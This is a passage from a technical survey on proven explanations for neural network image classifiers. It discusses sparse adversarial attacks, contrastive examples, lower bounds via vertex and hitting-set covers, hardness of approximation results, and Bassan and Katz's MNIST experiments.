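High dimension alone does not make very small contrastive examples unavoidable. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) describes a classifier that is mostly free of them, for data simple enough to analyse mathematically. There are two classes, and each input is the average for its class plus normally distributed noise. In the simplest version, each of the n features has an average of +1/√n in one class and −1/√n in the other, and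 the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1. A single feature reveals almost nothing about the class, but the sign of the sum of all the features gives the right class 84% of the time.

Features in this model can take any value, so a large enough change to one feature changes the answer of any linear classifier that uses it. Delgosha and colleagues' classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. For example, the products 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 add up to 0.8. If an attacker turns 0.4 into −1,000, the ordinary sum becomes −999.6. With k = 1, the classifier discards 0.3 and −1,000, and the other three products add up to 0.1, which is still positive, so the answer stays the same.

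As n grows, the accuracy of this classifier under attack approaches 84%, provided that the number of features the attacker changes grows more slowly than √(n/log n). If the attacker can change √n log n features, no classifier does much better than guessing, because the attacker can give each feature the same distribution in both classes. The classes barely differ on any one feature, so this requires changing each feature with a probability of only about 1/√n, or about √n features in total.

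For large enough n, most inputs in this model have no contrastive singletons or pairs, even though the allowed range is unlimited. But the proof is weak at realistic sizes. For 150,528 features, the formula guarantees only about 58% accuracy when one feature can change, and no better than guessing when three can.

The classifier of Delgosha and colleagues can be built as a ReLU network, because a ReLU network can sort numbers and add up the middle ones. It is therefore a counterexample to their claim, which cites Shamir and colleagues, that every ReLU network fails against such attacks. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines this kind of sum with training on altered inputs and proves the result is close to optimal for the same model. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a network design that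 uses such sums in its first layer.

A second version of the model has one feature that is more informative than the rest. With a million features, its average is 0.01 and the others average about 0.001. Up to logarithmic factors, a classifier that uses this feature can withstand roughly 100 changes, while one that discards it can withstand roughly 1,000. Training for accuracy alone favours keeping the informative feature, so ordinary training may produce the uneven influence that makes singletons possible.

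### Changing only the resolution

Images of digits and photographs differ in content as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. Two experiments avoided this problem by enlarging images without adding detail.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy did not depend on the size, but the networks became more vulnerable to tiny changes in all the pixels. The sum of their sensitivities to the input numbers grew roughly as √n, where n is how many input numbers there are. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies n by 64, so a sum that grows as √n increases eightfold and the average sensitivity to one number falls to an eighth.

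Training on altered images weakened the effect of image size on vulnerability, and enough of this training removed the effect but lowered accuracy somewhat. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way in a test that used shrunken photographs from a 12-class version of ImageNet instead of enlarged small ones.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels per side to 56 and 112. With ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were easier to attack. But the team also proved that the best possible classifier for 56-pixel digits can withstand changes twice as large in Euclidean length as the best one for 28-pixel digits, matching the doubled length of the image itself. Networks trained on altered images followed this prediction, so the weakness at high resolution came from ordinary training and not from the number of pixels.

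They then compared the 56-by-56-pixel digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have about as many input values and the same number of classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack, whether or not they had been trained on altered images, so the content of the images mattered more than the number of input values.

Neither experiment measured how many pixels an attack must change, but an example shows that resolution alone does not determine this number. Suppose an image has a singleton, and that pixel must go all the way from black to white to change the answer. Enlarge the image so that each pixel becomes a block of nine identical copies, and add a first step to the network that reduces each block to one number. If this step averages the block, an attacker must change all nine copies. If it takes the median, five are enough, and if it uses only the middle pixel, one is enough. All three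 versions of the network give the same answers on every enlarged image.

### What networks learn from their data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples can be explained by patterns in the training images that predict the class well but are fragile and make no sense to people. They call these patterns "non-robust features", and a single feature can involve many pixels.

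In one experiment, researchers altered images slightly to make a network choose a wrong class, labelled the images with that class, and trained a new network on them. A picture that looked like a dog might have the label "cat". The new network still learned to classify unaltered images, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

This account allows for singletons. The grey specks in Ignatiev and colleagues' fake digits were a fragile pattern of this kind, because changing one pixel could add or remove a speck. But the theory doesn't predict how many pixels such patterns usually involve.

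Researchers also disagree about how useful the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as ordinary patterns, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that some adversarial examples may not use these patterns directly. It calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. Many sparse attacks may be of this type. Most of the photographs that Modas and colleagues altered to mislead one network did not mislead another, although networks trained on the same data should learn many of the same patterns.

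More recent work studies superposition, in which a network stores more patterns than it has dimensions, so the patterns' directions overlap. For example, a ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 internal numbers, so the classes cannot all have perpendicular directions in the space of those numbers.

A small example shows how this can create a singleton. A network has four inputs between 0 and 1, one for each of four classes, and should predict the class with the largest input. It computes only two internal numbers, x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, and uses them as the scores for classes 1 and 2 and their negatives as the scores for classes 3 and 4. For the input (1, 0.6, 0, 0), the scores are 1, 0.6, −1 and −0.6, so the network correctly predicts class 1. Raising x₃ to 0.5 lowers the score of class 1 to 0.5, and the prediction switches to class 2, although x₁ is still the largest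 input. Feature 3 is therefore a contrastive singleton. It would not be one if each class had its own internal number, because x₁ is already 1 and x₃ cannot exceed it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to pass 100 patterns through 20 internal units. They controlled the overlap by varying how often the patterns occurred. More overlap generally made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the patterns formed pairs with opposite directions, as in the example with four inputs. Training on altered inputs reduced the overlap.

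Overlap could not be controlled directly in full-sized networks, but the internal activity of a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks was easier to break down into separate patterns, which suggests less overlap.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a task like the one with four inputs. From the directions in each network, they calculated the most damaging change of a given Euclidean length. The changes that an ordinary attack found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, where 1 means the same direction. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, but they describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

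Both papers explain attacks as many small effects adding up, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, but in these papers the effects add up inside the network. The most damaging change in Stevinson and colleagues' calculation alters every input in proportion to its effect on the difference between two class scores. An attacker who could alter only a few inputs would choose those with the largest effects, so the calculation might help predict which features belong to small contrastive examples, though neither paper tested this. In the example with four inputs, one feature controls a whole pattern, whereas a pattern in a photograph may depend on hundreds of pixels, each with little influence.

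### Which claim each theory supports

| Theory or result | Tiny changes to every feature are enough | Changing a shrinking fraction is enough | Changing one or two features is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation in a linear score (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Yes, if the margin grows more slowly than n | Only if the margin grows more slowly than n | Only with a small margin or a very influential feature |
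| Sensitivity to each input (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues) | Yes, after ordinary training | Suggests about √n features if the margin stays the same | No, because the influence of a typical feature shrinks |
| Concentration of measure (Shafahi and colleagues; Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Yes, in similar theorems for Euclidean distance | Yes, about √n features, if they are independent or the images are spread out | No |
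| Gaussian mixtures (Delgosha and colleagues) | Not studied | Yes, about √n features for any classifier | No, because a classifier can withstand such changes |
| Fragile patterns in the data (Ilyas and colleagues) | Yes | Possible | Possible if a pattern depends on very few pixels |
| Superposition (Gorton and Lewis; Stevinson and colleagues) | Yes | Possible | Possible if one feature controls a whole pattern |

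High dimension therefore makes it plausible that altering a small fraction of a large image is enough to change the prediction, but it gives no reason to expect contrastive examples with only one or two features. Whether these exist depends on the input's margin and on how unevenly the network responds to the input's features, so an algorithm that relies on them has to search for them in each input.

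## How small contrastive examples bound the size of an explanation

Bassan and Katz's algorithm runs two searches at the same time. One finds an explanation, whose size is an upper bound on the size of the minimum explanation. The other collects small contrastive examples and computes a lower bound from them. The upper bound divided by the lower bound is the approximation ratio. For example, if the explanation has 7 features and the lower bound is 5, the explanation is at most 1.4 times as large as the minimum.

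### Searching from above and from below

The upper search starts with the set of all features and tries removing each one in turn. After each removal, the verifier checks whether the remaining set is still an explanation. If it is, the feature stays out and counts as free. If not, the feature goes back in permanently. One pass over the features is enough to reach a minimal explanation, because a feature that had to stay still has to stay later, when more features are free. For a digit of 784 pixels, that takes 784 queries.

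Bassan and Katz try to free the least influential features first, because the order affects the size of the resulting explanation. They rank the features with LIME, a tool that estimates each feature's influence from the network's output on altered copies of the input.

The lower search tests every feature to see whether it is a singleton. It then tests every pair of the remaining features. The lower bound is

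|singletons| + |minimum vertex cover of the pairs|

The two numbers can be added because the pairs contain no singletons, so no feature counts twice.

Both searches can stop early without giving a false result. The upper search's current set is always an explanation, though it may not be minimal yet. If the lower search has missed some pairs, its bound can only be too low.

### Why singletons are cheap to find

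Bassan and Katz report that verifiers answer singleton queries quickly in practice. Their experiments use networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, and the speed is easy to explain if those units are ReLUs. Suppose one pixel goes from black to white while the other 783 stay fixed. The input to each of the first 30 units then changes linearly, so each unit switches on or off at most once. This divides the pixel's range into at most 31 intervals. Within each interval, each of the ten units in the next layer can also switch at most once, which gives at most 341 intervals in all. Every class score is linear within an interval, so checking the two ends is enough.

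With two free pixels, the same reasoning gives at most 26,096 regions. With all the pixels free, the 40 units could in principle have 2⁴⁰ on-off patterns, about a trillion. The upper search therefore slows down as it frees more pixels. The lower search never frees more than two at a time, but it has many pairs to check, 306,936 for a digit without singletons.

### How each search can help the other

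The lower search lets the upper search skip many of its slowest queries. The upper search can keep every singleton without querying the verifier. If a and b form a contrastive pair and the upper search has freed a, it must keep b, which also requires no query.

The upper search could also help the lower search, although the published pseudocode does not include this. Suppose the upper search has proved that 600 pixels of a digit can all vary together without changing the answer. Then none of the 179,700 pairs among those pixels is contrastive, and the lower search can skip checking them, which is more than half of its work.

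Bassan and Katz add two shortcuts to the upper search. One uses binary search to free whole blocks of features at once. If LIME ranked the features perfectly, all those that can be freed would come before all those that must stay, and a binary search would find the boundary in about ten queries for 784 features. Because the ranking is imperfect, the program starts a new binary search after each feature that must stay, so the method saves the most queries when the explanation is small.

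The other shortcut uses the altered input that the verifier returns to show that freeing a feature f can change the answer. The program can return f to its original value, hold the free features at their altered values, and test the remaining features one at a time. Any feature that now changes the answer forms a contrastive example with the free features, so it must stay in the explanation. Each test frees only one feature and takes about as little computation as a singleton query. A feature that doesn't change the answer in this test still needs a full query, because it might do so with other values of the free features.

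### The five-feature example

In the earlier classifier, the weights are 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the input scores 14, and "yes" requires a score of at least 10. The lower search tests the five features one at a time and finds {1}. It then tests the six pairs among features 2 to 5 and finds {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}. It takes two features to include at least one from each of these pairs, so the lower bound is 1 + 2 = 3.

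The upper search tries the features in order of weight, starting with the smallest. With feature 5 free, the score can fall to 13, and with feature 4 also free, it can fall to 11, so the search frees both. Freeing feature 3 too would let the score fall to 8, so feature 3 stays fixed, as do features 2 and 1 for the same reason. The resulting explanation, {1,2,3}, is the same size as the lower bound, so the approximation ratio is 3/3 = 1, which proves that no explanation is smaller.

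If the lower search finishes first, the upper search needs only two queries instead of five. Feature 1 must stay fixed because it is a singleton, and once feature 4 is free, features 2 and 3 must also stay fixed because of the pairs {2,4} and {3,4}.

### A greedy cover can be too large

The formula requires the minimum vertex cover. Bassan and Katz note that exact solvers often find it quickly, but in their experiments they used "the classic 2-approximating greedy algorithm". It picks a pair with neither feature in the cover, adds both features, and repeats until every pair has at least one feature in the cover.

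The pairs the greedy algorithm picks have no features in common. Any cover needs at least one feature from each of them, so the minimum cover size is at least the number of picked pairs, which is half the size of the greedy cover. The full size of the greedy cover is not a safe lower bound because it can exceed the minimum.

The full size of a greedy cover is not always a valid lower bound on the size of an explanation. Suppose a classifier has two features, a and b, and answers "yes" if at least one of them is 1. When both are 1, the only minimal contrastive example is {a,b}, and {a} alone is an explanation. The greedy cover is {a,b}, so using its full size would give a lower bound of 2. The ratio of the explanation's size to that bound would then be 1/2, which is impossible because no explanation can be smaller than the minimum.

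Bassan and Katz do not mention halving the size of the greedy cover. If they did not halve it, some of their lower bounds may be too high, and the ratio they can guarantee may be up to twice the one they report. The error is smaller when singletons make up most of the bound. For example, with an explanation of 90 features, 40 singletons and a greedy cover of 20 features, the reported ratio would be 90/(40 + 20) = 1.5 and the guaranteed ratio would be 90/(40 + 10) = 1.8.

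Halving can also loosen the bound. In the five-feature example, the greedy algorithm picks one side of the triangle and stops with a cover of two, which happens to be the minimum. The safe bound counts only the picked pair, so the total falls to 2 and the ratio rises to 1.5, even though the explanation has minimum size.

Efficient algorithms can find the largest possible number of disjoint pairs, which can give a better bound than a greedy algorithm does. In the chain {a,b}, {b,c}, {c,d}, a greedy algorithm that picks {b,c} first finds only one disjoint pair, but {a,b} and {c,d} are disjoint, so every cover needs at least two features.

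A linear program gives a lower bound at least as good. It assigns each feature a weight between 0 and 1, requires the two weights in every pair to add up to at least 1, and minimizes the total weight. An ordinary cover is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1, so the smallest total is never larger than the size of the minimum cover. For the triangle, the best weights are ½ each, for a total of 1.5. A cover has a whole number of features, so the triangle's cover must have at least 2, which restores the lower bound of 3 for the five-feature example.

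### Larger sets need a joint hitting set

The lower search can also use contrastive examples of three or more features. In an appendix to the full version of their paper, Bassan and Katz propose finding a separate minimum hitting set for each size of example and adding up the results. The conference version omits the appendix and refers readers to the full version.

This sum can be larger than the size of the smallest explanation. Consider a classifier with four features that outputs "yes" if a is 1, or if b is 1 and at least one of c and d is 1. When all four features are 1, the minimal contrastive examples are {a,b} and {a,c,d}. Each has a hitting set of one feature, so the appendix's formula gives 1 + 1 = 2. But {a} hits both sets and is an explanation by itself, so the smallest explanation has size 1.

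Adding works for singletons and pairs because a singleton cannot overlap a pair. A minimal contrastive example of three features cannot contain a whole pair, but it can share one feature with a pair, as in this example. The overcount can grow with every size added. If there were one contrastive example of each size from 2 to 10, all containing a, the formula would give 9 even though {a} hits them all. The reported experiments used only singletons and pairs, so this error does not affect them.

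The correct bound uses one hitting set for contrastive examples of all sizes together:

LB = min |H|, where H ∩ C ≠ ∅ for every contrastive example C found so far

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) used this bound before Bassan and Katz did. Its algorithm computes a smallest hitting set for the contrastive examples found so far, and a solver checks whether that set is an explanation. If it is, it must be a minimum explanation. If not, the solver returns an input that changes the answer, which yields a new contrastive example, and the algorithm repeats.

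In the five-feature example, a run could go as follows.

| Smallest hitting set tried | Lower bound at this point | New contrastive example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | {1} |
| {1} | 1 | {2,3} |
| {1,2} | 2 | {3,4} |
| {1,3} | 2 | {2,4} |
| {1,2,3} | 3 | None, so this is a minimum explanation |

Small hitting sets leave nearly all the features free, so the queries are among the hardest for a verifier to answer. Bassan and Katz avoid these queries by looking only at contrastive examples of one or two features, but they may never reach the true minimum.

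Large contrastive examples are easiest to use when they do not overlap, because each one then adds 1 to the bound. Bassan and Katz apply this to bundles, their groups of neighbouring pixels. If altering the pixels in one bundle can change the answer, every explanation must contain at least one of those pixels. With 50 bundles, the lower search needs at most 50 queries for single bundles and 1,225 for pairs. But a contrastive bundle of 20 pixels raises the bound by only 1, even if every explanation must contain ten of its pixels.

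### When the bound is zero

Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of 101 features, each 0 or 1, and all of them are 1. Changing the answer requires setting 51 features to 0, and guaranteeing it requires holding 51 at 1, so the smallest contrastive example and the minimum explanation both have 51 features. The upper search finds a minimum explanation whatever order it uses. But no contrastive example has only one or two features, so the lower bound is 0 and the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is undefined.

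Changing the number of votes required for "yes" shows how abruptly the bound can fail.

| Votes needed for "yes" | Smallest contrastive example | Minimum explanation | Lower bound with an exact cover | Lower bound from disjoint pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 99 | 3 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 51 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the number of votes needed from 100 to 99 leaves the classifier almost the same, but the exact bound goes from perfect to useless. Most of the digits that Deng and colleagues tested resemble the third row in this respect, because they had no contrastive example of three or fewer pixels.

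A single contrastive example raises the lower bound to 1, because it shows that the empty set is not an explanation. For the majority vote, raising the bound much further takes an enormous number of them. Proving that {1, 2, …, 51} is less than twice the minimum size requires a lower bound of 26, so the collection must include, for every set of 25 features, a contrastive example that the set fails to hit. A contrastive example of 51 features leaves 50 others, and only sets of 25 drawn from those 50 fail to hit it. Covering every set of 25 therefore takes at least 2.5 billion contrastive examples. Proving the exact minimum of 51 takes all of the roughly 2 × 10²⁹ contrastive examples of that size. A person can see the answer from the symmetry of the vote, but the hitting-set method cannot use that symmetry.

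Small contrastive examples are easier to find, and they also allow larger lower bounds on the size of an explanation. If an input has m features and its smallest contrastive example has k, at most m/k of its contrastive examples can be disjoint. The linear program, extended to larger sets, can prove a bound of at most m/k rounded up, because a weight of 1/k on every feature meets all its requirements. For the majority vote, that limit is 101/51 rounded up to 2, far below the true minimum of 51. If the smallest contrastive example of a photograph had 20 of its 50,176 pixels, neither method could prove that an explanation needs more than 2,509 pixels. With pairs, the limit would be 25,088.

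### What no fast algorithm can guarantee

The greedy algorithm always finds a vertex cover at most twice as large as the minimum, and for decades researchers tried to find out whether a fast algorithm could do better. *No Small Linear Program Approximates Vertex Cover Within a Factor 2−ɛ* recounts that Dinur and Safra proved in 2005 that getting within a factor of 1.3606 is NP-hard. Khot, Minzer and Safra later raised this factor to about 1.414. Khot and Regev showed in 2008 that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, getting within any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard.

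The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes a value from a fixed list and each rule links two variables, so that the value of either one determines what the other must be. It states that, if the list is long enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Together with Khot and Regev's result, this proof settles the question for vertex cover. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a proof of the same limit that does not use the conjecture.

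These results also apply to lower bounds. If no further pair can be added to a set of disjoint pairs, the number of pairs in the set is at least half the size of the minimum cover. No fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction larger than half for every collection of pairs, unless P = NP. An exact solver may still do much better on the pairs from a particular image.

For any collection of feature pairs, there is a neural network whose minimal contrastive examples are exactly those pairs. Its features are 0 or 1, and all are 1 in the input. The network has one hidden unit for each pair {a,b}, which computes ReLU(1 − a − b). This unit outputs 1 if both features are 0, and 0 otherwise. The network answers "no" if any of these units outputs 1. The explanations are then exactly the vertex covers of the pairs, so approximating the minimum explanation within any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard even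 for networks with a single hidden layer.

When contrastive examples have up to k features, the greedy algorithm adds all the features of each set it picks, and the resulting explanation is within a factor of k of the smallest possible size. Bassan and Katz cite a paper by Dinur and colleagues as proof that no fast algorithm can do better. According to *Inapproximability of Minimum Vertex Cover on k-Uniform k-Partite Hypergraphs*, that paper proved a slightly weaker limit, just below k − 1. But Khot and Regev's theorem also covers larger sets and gives a limit of k, so the claim is now correct.

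The limits are much worse when an algorithm has only the network and must find the contrastive examples itself. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation whose size is within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the minimum, where n is the number of inputs and ε is any fixed number above 0. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with n and does not give an exact factor for a given network. For scale, the square root of n is 28 when a network has 784 inputs.

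Finding a small explanation remains hard even if the explanation only has to hold most of the time. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) considers explanations that preserve the answer with a given probability when the other features take random values. It proves that, for every ε above 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases. In the first, some set of at most n^ε features preserves the answer with probability 1 − ε. In the second, no set of fewer than n − n^ε features preserves it even with probability ε. With 10,000 features and ε = ¼, this means that at most 10 features are enough to preserve the answer 75% of the time in the first case, while even 9,989 features cannot preserve it 25% of the time in the second. The result applies to decision trees, which people often regard as easy to interpret.

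### The 2026 theorem and its setting

The theorem of Bassan and colleagues rules out any bounded approximation of the smallest explanation for a single prediction unless P = NP. It covers neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine the answers of many decision trees, but it defines an explanation differently from the bounding algorithm. In the theorem's definition, the features outside the explanation take their values from the inputs in a fixed dataset, rather than running through every value in an allowed range, and the answer must stay the same with at least a chosen probability.

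The proof needs only a dataset with a single all-zero input and a required probability of 1. A set of features is then an explanation if the network's answer stays the same when every feature outside the set is changed to 0, so checking a set takes only one run of the network.

To show that finding a small explanation is still hard, the proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables that is false when all of them are true. It builds a network that outputs "yes" if the formula is true or if all n variables are true. The input to explain has every variable true, so the output is "yes", and the set of all features is an explanation. A smaller set is an explanation only if the formula is true when the variables in the set are true and the rest are false. So a smaller explanation exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment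 exists is NP-complete.

The "bounded" factors that the theorem rules out cannot include n, because the set of all n features is at most n times as large as any non-empty minimum. The theorem can rule out every constant factor, but this takes a step that the published proof omits. Suppose the formula has 10 variables, and we add 990 more that matter only to the condition that all variables are true. If some assignment makes the formula true, there is an explanation with at most 9 features. Otherwise, the smallest explanation has 1,000. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 would return at most 900 features in the first case and 1,000 in the second, which would solve the NP-complete problem. Adding more variables rules out larger factors in the same way.

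The hitting-set theorem does not hold for these explanations, because adding a feature to an explanation can make it invalid. If the formula is true only when variable 1 is true and all the others are false, {1} is an explanation but {1,2} is not. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to the explanations that Bassan and Katz approximate, although the other hardness results show that those are difficult too.

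### Why one input can still have a proven ratio

Hardness results of this kind concern algorithms that run in polynomial time and give the same guarantee for every network and input. Bassan and Katz's algorithm meets neither condition, because its verifier can take exponential time and the algorithm guarantees no particular ratio in advance. It computes a ratio for each input, which may be 1, 5 or undefined.

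When the ratio is good, the evidence for the lower bound can be short and easy to check. In the five-feature example, the evidence is four altered inputs, one for each minimal contrastive example, and a check that no two features hit all four sets. For a real network, the upper bound still depends on a verifier's proof.

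## What the bounds achieved and whether they scale

In 2022, Bassan and Katz measured how close their explanations came to the minimum size on image classifiers with 40 hidden units. Researchers have since proved explanations correct for image classifiers with thousands of units, but the systems they used do not compute a lower bound on the minimum. The 2022 measurements are therefore still the main evidence on how well the bounds work.

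### One hour per image

Bassan and Katz trained one network on MNIST digits, with 96.6% accuracy, and one on Fashion-MNIST, with 87.6%. Each had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, and ten output classes. They chose 100 images for each network and gave their program an hour per image on a single processor core. Each pixel could take any value in its range.

After an hour, the average approximation ratio was 1.61 for MNIST and 1.19 for Fashion-MNIST. An appendix table gives 1.23 for Fashion-MNIST, and Bassan and Katz use that figure to compare single pixels with groups of pixels.

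Only 16% of the MNIST runs finished within the hour. In the other 84%, the upper search still had pixels to test when time ran out, so those ratios describe explanations that may not be minimal. The average run time was 3,264.5 seconds. If unfinished runs count as 3,600 seconds each, the finished ones took about 25 minutes on average.

All the Fashion-MNIST runs finished, taking 141 seconds on average. Bassan and Katz report that this less accurate network tended to have larger explanations and shorter run times, which made its results less meaningful. When more pixels must stay fixed, the verifier has less to search. The better ratio therefore came from the network whose explanations left out less of the image.

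Testing all 306,936 pairs of pixels in 141 seconds would take more than 2,000 verifier queries a second. Either most pixels were singletons, leaving few pairs to test, or the program stopped looking for pairs once it had a minimal explanation. If it stopped early, more time might have raised the lower bound.

Bassan and Katz also compared their program with an earlier algorithm that frees one feature at a time, which they rebuilt with the same verifier. On MNIST, their program settled whether to keep or free 40.4% more pixels within the hour, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller. When they switched off each shortcut in turn, they found that the largest gain in pixels settled came from testing pixels one at a time against an altered input the verifier had already found, and the largest reduction in explanation size came from binary search.

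### How favourable the test was

The 100 images were those on which each network was least confident, meaning the top two classes had nearly equal scores. They made up at most 1% of each dataset. Bassan and Katz chose them because an explanation is most useful when a decision is unclear, and such images tend to have larger explanations, which gives the program more to do.

Singletons should also be most common on these images, so results for ordinary images could be much worse. The lower bound would be zero for most of the digit and clothing images that Deng and colleagues tested. Bassan and Katz did explain some high-confidence images, to get smaller explanations for their illustrations, but they give no ratios for those.

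A good ratio is also easier to reach when the explanation is large. A 700-pixel explanation with 590 known singletons has a ratio of 1.19, although it covers nearly the whole image. A 20-pixel explanation with 4 known singletons has a worse ratio of 5 but is much easier to read.

Bassan and Katz do not say whether 1.61 is the average of 100 ratios or the ratio of two average sizes. The difference matters if some images had no singletons or pairs, because the ratios for those images would be undefined, and a ratio of averages would not show this.

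They also do not say whether they halved the greedy vertex cover. If they did not, the guaranteed ratio for MNIST could be as high as 3.22. It is probably well below that, because they report that the lower bound rose steeply at first, as the program found many singletons, and that progress on pairs was then slow.

### Groups of pixels

Bassan and Katz repeated the experiment with bundles, using a standard image-segmentation program to group neighbouring pixels. Every run now finished within the hour.

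| Dataset | Features | Runs finished | Average time | Ratio to the minimum bundle explanation | Ratio to the minimum pixel explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels | 16% | 3,264.5 s | – | 1.61 |
| MNIST | Bundles | 100% | 115.3 s | 1.49 | 5.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 100% | 140.8 s | – | 1.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bundles | 100% | 119.6 s | 1.15 | 1.62 |

The two ratios for bundles differ in how many pixels they count for each contrastive bundle. Suppose an explanation has 12 bundles of 5 pixels each, and 8 of those bundles can change the answer on their own. Any explanation made of whole bundles must include all 8, which is 40 pixels, so the ratio to the minimum bundle explanation is 60/40 = 1.5. An explanation made of single pixels might need only one pixel from each of the 8, so the ratio to the minimum pixel explanation is 60/8 = 7.5.

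Dividing one ratio by the other gives a rough size for the bundles that contributed to the bound, about 3.4 pixels for MNIST and 1.4 for Fashion-MNIST. This would explain why bundles made a large difference to the MNIST runs but little to the others.

Bassan and Katz suggest a way to recover some of the lost precision but did not use it in the experiments. After finding a contrastive bundle, the program can search inside it for singletons and pairs. Bundles do not overlap, so the bounds from different bundles can be added together.

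### From a digit to a photograph

A 227 by 227 photograph has 51,529 pixels, so an explanation of 5,000 pixels covers about a tenth of it. To guarantee that this explanation is at most twice the minimum size, the program needs enough contrastive examples that any set containing a pixel from each has at least 2,500 pixels. One successful one-pixel attack proves only that every explanation has at least one pixel, which guarantees only that this explanation is at most 5,000 times the minimum size.

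| Known contrastive examples | Pixels needed to hit them all | Ratio for an explanation of 5,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 singleton | 1 | 5,000 |
| 50 singletons | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 pairs that all share one pixel | 1 | 5,000 |
| 2,500 pairs with no pixel in common | 2,500 | 2 |
| 1,250 separate triangles, each with three pairs | 2,500 | 2 |
| 2,500 sets of 20 pixels with no pixel in common | 2,500 | 2 |

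Vargas and Su's results for LeNet on small colour images imply an average of roughly fifty singletons per image, among images that had at least one. Even fifty singletons would leave a ratio of 100 here.

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary ImageNet networks, since attacks on them usually succeed by changing at most 20 pixels. But 2,500 separate sets of 20 would cover 50,000 pixels, or 97% of the photograph. Nearly every part of the image, including plain background, would have to contain its own small contrastive example.

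The number of queries also grows quickly. Testing each pixel of the photograph alone takes 51,529 queries, or about 14 hours at one second each. Testing every pair takes about 1.33 billion queries, or 42 years. Splitting the photograph into 500 bundles of about 103 pixels and testing only the pairs inside each bundle would reduce this to about 2.6 million queries, or a month, but it would miss every pair that spans two bundles.

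A lower bound, however, only requires enough contrastive examples, which an attack can find without testing every pair or using a verifier. After each success, the attack can start again while holding fixed the pixels it has already used. Each new success then gives a contrastive example that does not overlap the earlier ones, which raises the bound by 1. This would work on a network of any size that one can run. The main obstacle is that a photograph may not have enough separate small contrastive examples.

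The upper bound requires proving that the other 46,529 pixels can all vary together without changing the network's answer, and there is no similar shortcut for this proof. Later research has mostly focused on the upper bound.

### Larger networks and narrower ranges

In 2023, Bassan, Amir and colleagues explained reactive systems, such as networks that steer a robot. These systems choose an action at every step, and an explanation lists the features at each step that together guarantee the whole series of actions. Each step limits what the system can encounter at the next, so a feature needed to explain one step alone may be unnecessary in the series. The researchers could compute minimum explanations exactly, so there was no gap to measure. But the networks were small. Izza and colleagues list this work among the methods limited to a few tens of units.

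Izza and colleagues themselves handled much larger networks by letting each pixel move only a short distance from its original value. For MNIST, the limit was between 0.003 and 0.15, depending on the network. (All limits here assume pixel values from 0 to 1.) Their program, SwiftXplain, puts the pixels in order and tests many cut-off points at once on 60 processor cores. For each cut-off, it fixes the pixels before it and uses the verifier to check whether the rest can vary safely. It then narrows the search to the one pixel that must also be fixed before the rest can vary safely, keeps that pixel fixed, and lets all later pixels vary.

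The tests of SwiftXplain covered six networks, with 25 images for each. The networks had up to about 10,000 units for MNIST and 95,000 for GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. On the hardest network for each dataset, a search that tested one pixel at a time failed to finish any image within four hours. SwiftXplain finished them all, in an average of 86 minutes for MNIST and 74 minutes for GTSRB. Its explanations averaged 116 of 784 pixels for MNIST and 174 of 1,024 for GTSRB.

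On the other four networks, both methods finished, and the average sizes of their explanations differed by at most four pixels. SwiftXplain was between 1.1 and 5.2 times as fast as the other method. The explanations are minimal, but Izza and colleagues did not compute lower bounds, so the size of the smallest possible explanation is unknown.

Contrastive examples found under similar limits suggest that lower bounds would have been poor. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) adapted the same parallel search to find minimal contrastive examples. On five networks, with limits from 0.008 to 0.15, these averaged 66 to 572 pixels, and finding one took between 18 seconds and 16 minutes. Smaller ones may exist, and the paper describes an algorithm for finding the smallest but reports no results from it.

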